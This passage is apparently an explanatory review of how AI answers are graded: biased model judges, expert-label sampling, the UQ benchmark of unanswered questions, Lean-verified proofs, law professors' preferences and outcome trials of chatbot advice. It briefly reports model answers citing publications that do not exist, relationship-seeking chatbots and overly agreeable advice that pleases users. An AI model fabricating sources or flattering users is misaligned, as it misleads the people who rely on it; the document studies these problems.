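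Choosing comparisons well helps little if the grades are biased. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a model grader made all the comparisons, and the method found 50% of the true top entries with neither improvement. Better selection of comparisons alone raised this to 51%, correcting the grader's bias alone raised it to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%.

### When triage misses the hard cases

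Many of these methods depend on predicting which cases are difficult, and results on medical replies give reason to doubt that such predictions will be accurate. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases doctors would disagree on. They measured success with the AUC, the chance that a case with disagreement gets a higher predicted risk than one without, so guessing scores 0.5. Simple features such as length and wording scored 0.58, and a numerical summary of the full text scored 0.485.

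An AUC of 0.58 is close to useless for triage. If the risk scores follow bell curves, sending doctors the riskiest fifth of cases would catch about 27% of the disagreements, compared with 20% for a random fifth. Doctors mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on borderline ones, but an evaluator learns which replies are borderline only after doctors have marked them. Prediction can work better in more standardised tasks. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of eye scans that reached an AUC of 0.78.

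A grader's mistakes might be easier to predict than disagreement between doctors. Until someone shows that they are, evaluators should give every reply a reasonable chance of reaching an expert. Poor triage then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If experts see only the flagged replies and the model grades the rest, any mistakes it makes on the unflagged replies stay in the score.

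### Where the labels come from

All these corrections apply only to the population from which the evaluator drew the expert-graded replies. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's real queries are closed questions and the rest are open-ended, and the model grader overstates the pass rate by 2 points on closed questions and 12 points on open-ended ones. Across all real queries, it overstates the pass rate by 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 12 = 9 points.

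If experts mark only replies to closed questions, the correction removes 2 points of error and leaves 7. Ten thousand more labels of the same kind would make the estimate of those 2 points more precise but leave the error at 7. The evaluator could do as well with 43 expert labels on randomly chosen real queries and no model grader, since the standard error would be about 7 points at a 70% pass rate. With 200 such labels, it would be 3.2 points. Experts take longer to grade open-ended replies and agree less about them, but the difference between 43 labels and 10,000 is large enough to outweigh both problems.

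*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that the examples in a grader's instructions can inflate its marks. It recommends checking the grader against people on each distribution of queries it will grade. The correction also brings the score closer to the experts' judgement, which may itself be wrong. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that PPI and a similar method did better on average than a small set of expert labels alone, but its tests counted the expert labels as correct.

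If 2% of messages describe medical symptoms, a random sample of 200 will include only about four of them. The hospital could instead draw 50 symptom messages and 150 others, correct the scores for each group separately, and weight the groups at 2% and 98%. In the plain PPI example, the standard error of the overall score would rise only from 2.8 to 3.1 points, and doctors would see 50 of the messages where a bad reply is most dangerous.

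## How are answers judged when no expert knows the right one?

All the corrections in the previous section assume that the experts' marks are correct, but experts can't always supply the right answer. An open mathematical problem has no known solution to check a proposed one against. A law professor may recognise a good explanation but be unable to write one as good in the time available. If a student asks whether to switch from civil to mechanical engineering, advisers who know all the facts may still disagree, because the answer depends partly on what the student values.

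### Questions nobody has answered

In August 2025 Nie and colleagues released UQ, a set of 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each question was at least two years old and had many views and upvotes. Language models selected questions that seemed well defined, difficult and objectively answerable, and people chose the final set from those.

Eight models then tried to answer all 500 questions. There was no answer key, so Nie and colleagues screened the answers with a validator, a model that ran three checks. In one check, it guessed the question from the answer and compared its guess with the real question. In another, it looked for factual and logical errors, and in the third it judged whether the answer was correct and complete. An answer had to pass each check three times before people looked at it.

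| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Unanswered questions collected | about 3,000,000 |
| After rules on age, views and votes | 33,916 |
| After screening by models | 7,685 |
| After human review | 500 |
| At least one answer passed the validator | 144 |
| People were able to check an answer | 91 |
| People judged an answer correct | 10 |

Only 11% of the questions that people checked had a correct answer. Many of the wrong answers cited publications that don't exist, and the validator didn't catch this. The share may be higher among the 53 unchecked questions, because people find it easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. Some of the rejected answers may also have been correct, but people checked those only in a small test. The models are now over a year old, and newer ones would probably solve more.

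This approach relies on checking an answer being easier than finding one, which is often true. Some UQ questions ask for the title of a science fiction book that someone half remembers. Finding it could mean searching through thousands of books, but checking a suggested title means looking at one. In mathematics, one counterexample can disprove a conjecture, and checking it may take one calculation. Long arguments are harder to check because one bad step can invalidate the whole argument, so the checker has to follow every step.

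Nie and colleagues compared how well models answer questions with how well they judge answers, using Humanity's Last Exam, which has an answer key. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly but was right 65% of the time when judging other models' answers. This gap is weaker evidence of skill at judging than it looks, because most of the answers were wrong. In their main test of validators, the published figures imply that only 65 of 500 answers were correct, so a validator that rejected every answer would have been right 87% of the time.

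The most precise validator passed 40 of the 500 answers, of which 16 were correct. Someone reading only those 40 would find that 40% were correct, compared with 13% of all 500, but would miss the other 49 correct answers. The validator is therefore useful for saving reviewers' time, but it is a poor way to score models. Four different models ranked first depending on which validator was used, so Nie and colleagues leave the ranking to people, including some who had asked the original questions.

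### When a computer can check every step

Mathematics has a much stronger check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody could read a proof that long, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

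The certification rested on four checks:

- The statement is really the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. As Cornelißen (2026), in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, points out, Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded it to suit the proof.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and produced the same file.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
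- The proof is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026) also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers took less than 28 minutes.

Here a program replaces the expert grader almost entirely. Experts have to vet the statement only once per problem, as they would an answer key, and it can then be used to grade every later attempt. Unlike an answer key, the statement can be written before anyone knows how to solve the problem. But the program establishes only that the proof is correct. According to Cornelißen, nobody understands the proof yet, so mathematicians still have to work out why it works and whether its ideas are useful elsewhere.

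Proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose can contain errors that Lean would reject. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that counts only the ones with problems found within a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspects more errors will turn up.

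Very few everyday queries can be checked like this.

### Experts who prefer answers they didn't write

Law is a good field for testing whether experts can recognise answers better than their own, because many legal questions have several defensible answers. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors from 14 US law schools who taught contract law from the same textbook. The professors submitted questions that students might ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. One was whether someone who promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race can withdraw the offer when the swimmers are halfway through.

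Each professor answered ten questions that other professors had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40, and NotebookLM could consult the textbook. The professors then saw pairs of unlabelled answers, never including their own, and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between two model answers. When the choice was between a professor's answer and a model's, they chose the model's 75% of the time.

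All 16 professors preferred the models' answers at least 56% of the time. The best professor's answers won 51% of comparisons with the models', and the weakest professor's won 3%. Professors flagged an average of 12.1% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to learning, and 3.5% of the models'.

The professors were asked to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid research, as if a queue of students were waiting. The result therefore shows that models beat a busy professor after class, which is a realistic comparison for a student, but not that they beat a professor who has more time and can do research.

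Fluent writing may also have helped the models. Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of the answers, including length, structure and readability, and used them to predict how often the models would win. The models won more often than predicted, so the features don't fully explain the preference. But the features were based on word choice and sentence structure, and an answer can sound authoritative in ways they don't capture. A more direct test would be to add one legal error to a good answer without changing its style, as Farrow and colleagues did with medical answers, and see whether professors notice.

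Salinas and colleagues also argue that the professors applied a shared professional standard, because they agreed with one another more often than the arithmetic minimum for the models' win rate. That baseline is too low, because two professors would agree so rarely only if they tended to pick different answers. Gemini won 76% of its comparisons with professors, so two professors choosing independently at that rate would agree about 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²).

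Surprisingly, the professors agreed most on policy questions, which have no single correct answer. On questions such as why contract law disfavours punitive damages, observed agreement was about 0.77, well above the 0.64 expected from a shared preference for Gemini alone. On hypothetical cases and questions of doctrine it was about 0.65, so there the professors shared little beyond that preference.

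The professors' choices between answers are a better gold label than the answers they wrote, because someone can recognise a good explanation without being able to write it in three minutes. If evaluators had used the written answers as references, a model would have lost marks for departing from answers that other professors liked less. Professors whose own answers did badly chose between answers in much the same way as those whose answers did well. We would expect this if recognising a good answer is a separate skill from writing one, but also if the same surface qualities swayed everyone.

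Experts choose less reliably between two answers when both are better than anything they would write, because they may miss subtle mistakes. More time and a chance to look up the cited cases would help. It would also help to ask them to verify particular claims before they choose, since a professor who can't improve on an answer can still check whether a cited case exists.

Salinas and colleagues found that a model grader matched the professors' majority choices as often as the most typical professor did, then used it to compare newer models. The grader ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and all the models above the professors. But the researchers had checked the grader only on answers from the professors and the two Google systems, so its ranking of the newer models is less certain.

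### Questions with no right answer

When the facts don't settle a question, evaluators can report the spread of expert views. Experts disagree a lot even when grading work in their own field. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, cites a study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation for a single professor's grade was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement.

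Averaging would make those grades more consistent. For five professors, the standard formula gives a reliability of 5 × 0.58 / (1 + 4 × 0.58) = 0.87. But averaging doesn't help when experts disagree about what matters, as the psychiatrists did. If six advisers tell the student to stay in civil engineering and four tell him to switch, an evaluator could instead grade whether the chatbot's reply explains both positions fairly and asks the student what matters to him. This rewards balance, but even a balanced reply may not help him decide.

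Evaluators can also ask the user, who knows his own priorities better than any panel, but people may like a reply that does them no good. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user with chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots made people feel 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment but had no detectable effect on their emotional health over a month. Users are also unlikely to mark down advice for telling them they are right, even if it harms them later. Stanford University (2026) quotes a researcher who worries that advice from overly agreeable chatbots will leave people less able to handle uncomfortable situations.

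### Measuring what happens afterwards

A third option is to measure whether people are better off later. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies instead. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

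Some time after the conversation, 75.6% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it. Their well-being, which the researchers combined into one score from ten questionnaires, was no better than the control group's (difference −0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). Immediately after the conversation, they had felt slightly worse than the control group, by 0.09.

In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models, including GPT-4o, above the top-voted advice on Reddit. From that ranking, we would have expected a better result. The two results are compatible, because advice can be better than Reddit's and still not improve someone's well-being within three weeks.

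Outcomes also depend on much more than the quality of the advice. In the trial, people who followed the personal advice improved by 0.11 more at follow-up than those who didn't. In the control group, people who followed suggestions about their hobbies also improved more than those who didn't, by 0.17, so the 0.11 difference isn't good evidence that the personal advice worked. Perhaps motivated people both follow advice and feel better, or perhaps some participants reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

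Another problem is that many people never use the help they are offered. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment with patients who were seeing a doctor, only 17% of those offered a chatbot used it. If the offer has no effect on anyone else, then:

effect on users = average effect of the offer / share who used it

An average effect of 1 point across everyone offered the chatbot would therefore mean an effect of about 6 points on those who used it. The 6-point estimate applies only to patients who would choose to use a chatbot.

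People also drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and only 439 answered again about a year later. If people who were doing badly were less likely to return, the average would look too good. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the people who left.

The chosen outcome may also be a poor measure of the advice. Telling the student with the sudden headache to go to hospital will probably make him more anxious that evening, even if it saves his life. Good career advice can take years to help, or turn out badly because the job market changes.

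Outcomes are easier to interpret when the problem is narrow and the measure fits it. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a chatbot meant to change how people think about a breakup. After a month, distress had fallen by 9.8 points among its users and 7.3 points in the control group, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. Exam preparation is another good case because test scores measure what the student wanted. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The law professors' strong preference for model answers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that students would learn more from them, and Salinas and colleagues don't claim it does.

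Even a well-designed outcome study needs many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a simple trial needs about:

people per group = 16 / d²

| Difference (d) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.26, as in the breakup study | 237 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |

The breakup study had only 173 responses across both groups after a month, and it describes that analysis as exploratory. The difference in outcomes between two good chatbots is probably smaller than the difference between a chatbot and no help, so a trial comparing two chatbots could need thousands of users and weeks of waiting. Outcome studies are therefore better suited to testing whether a kind of advice helps people than to choosing between the latest models.
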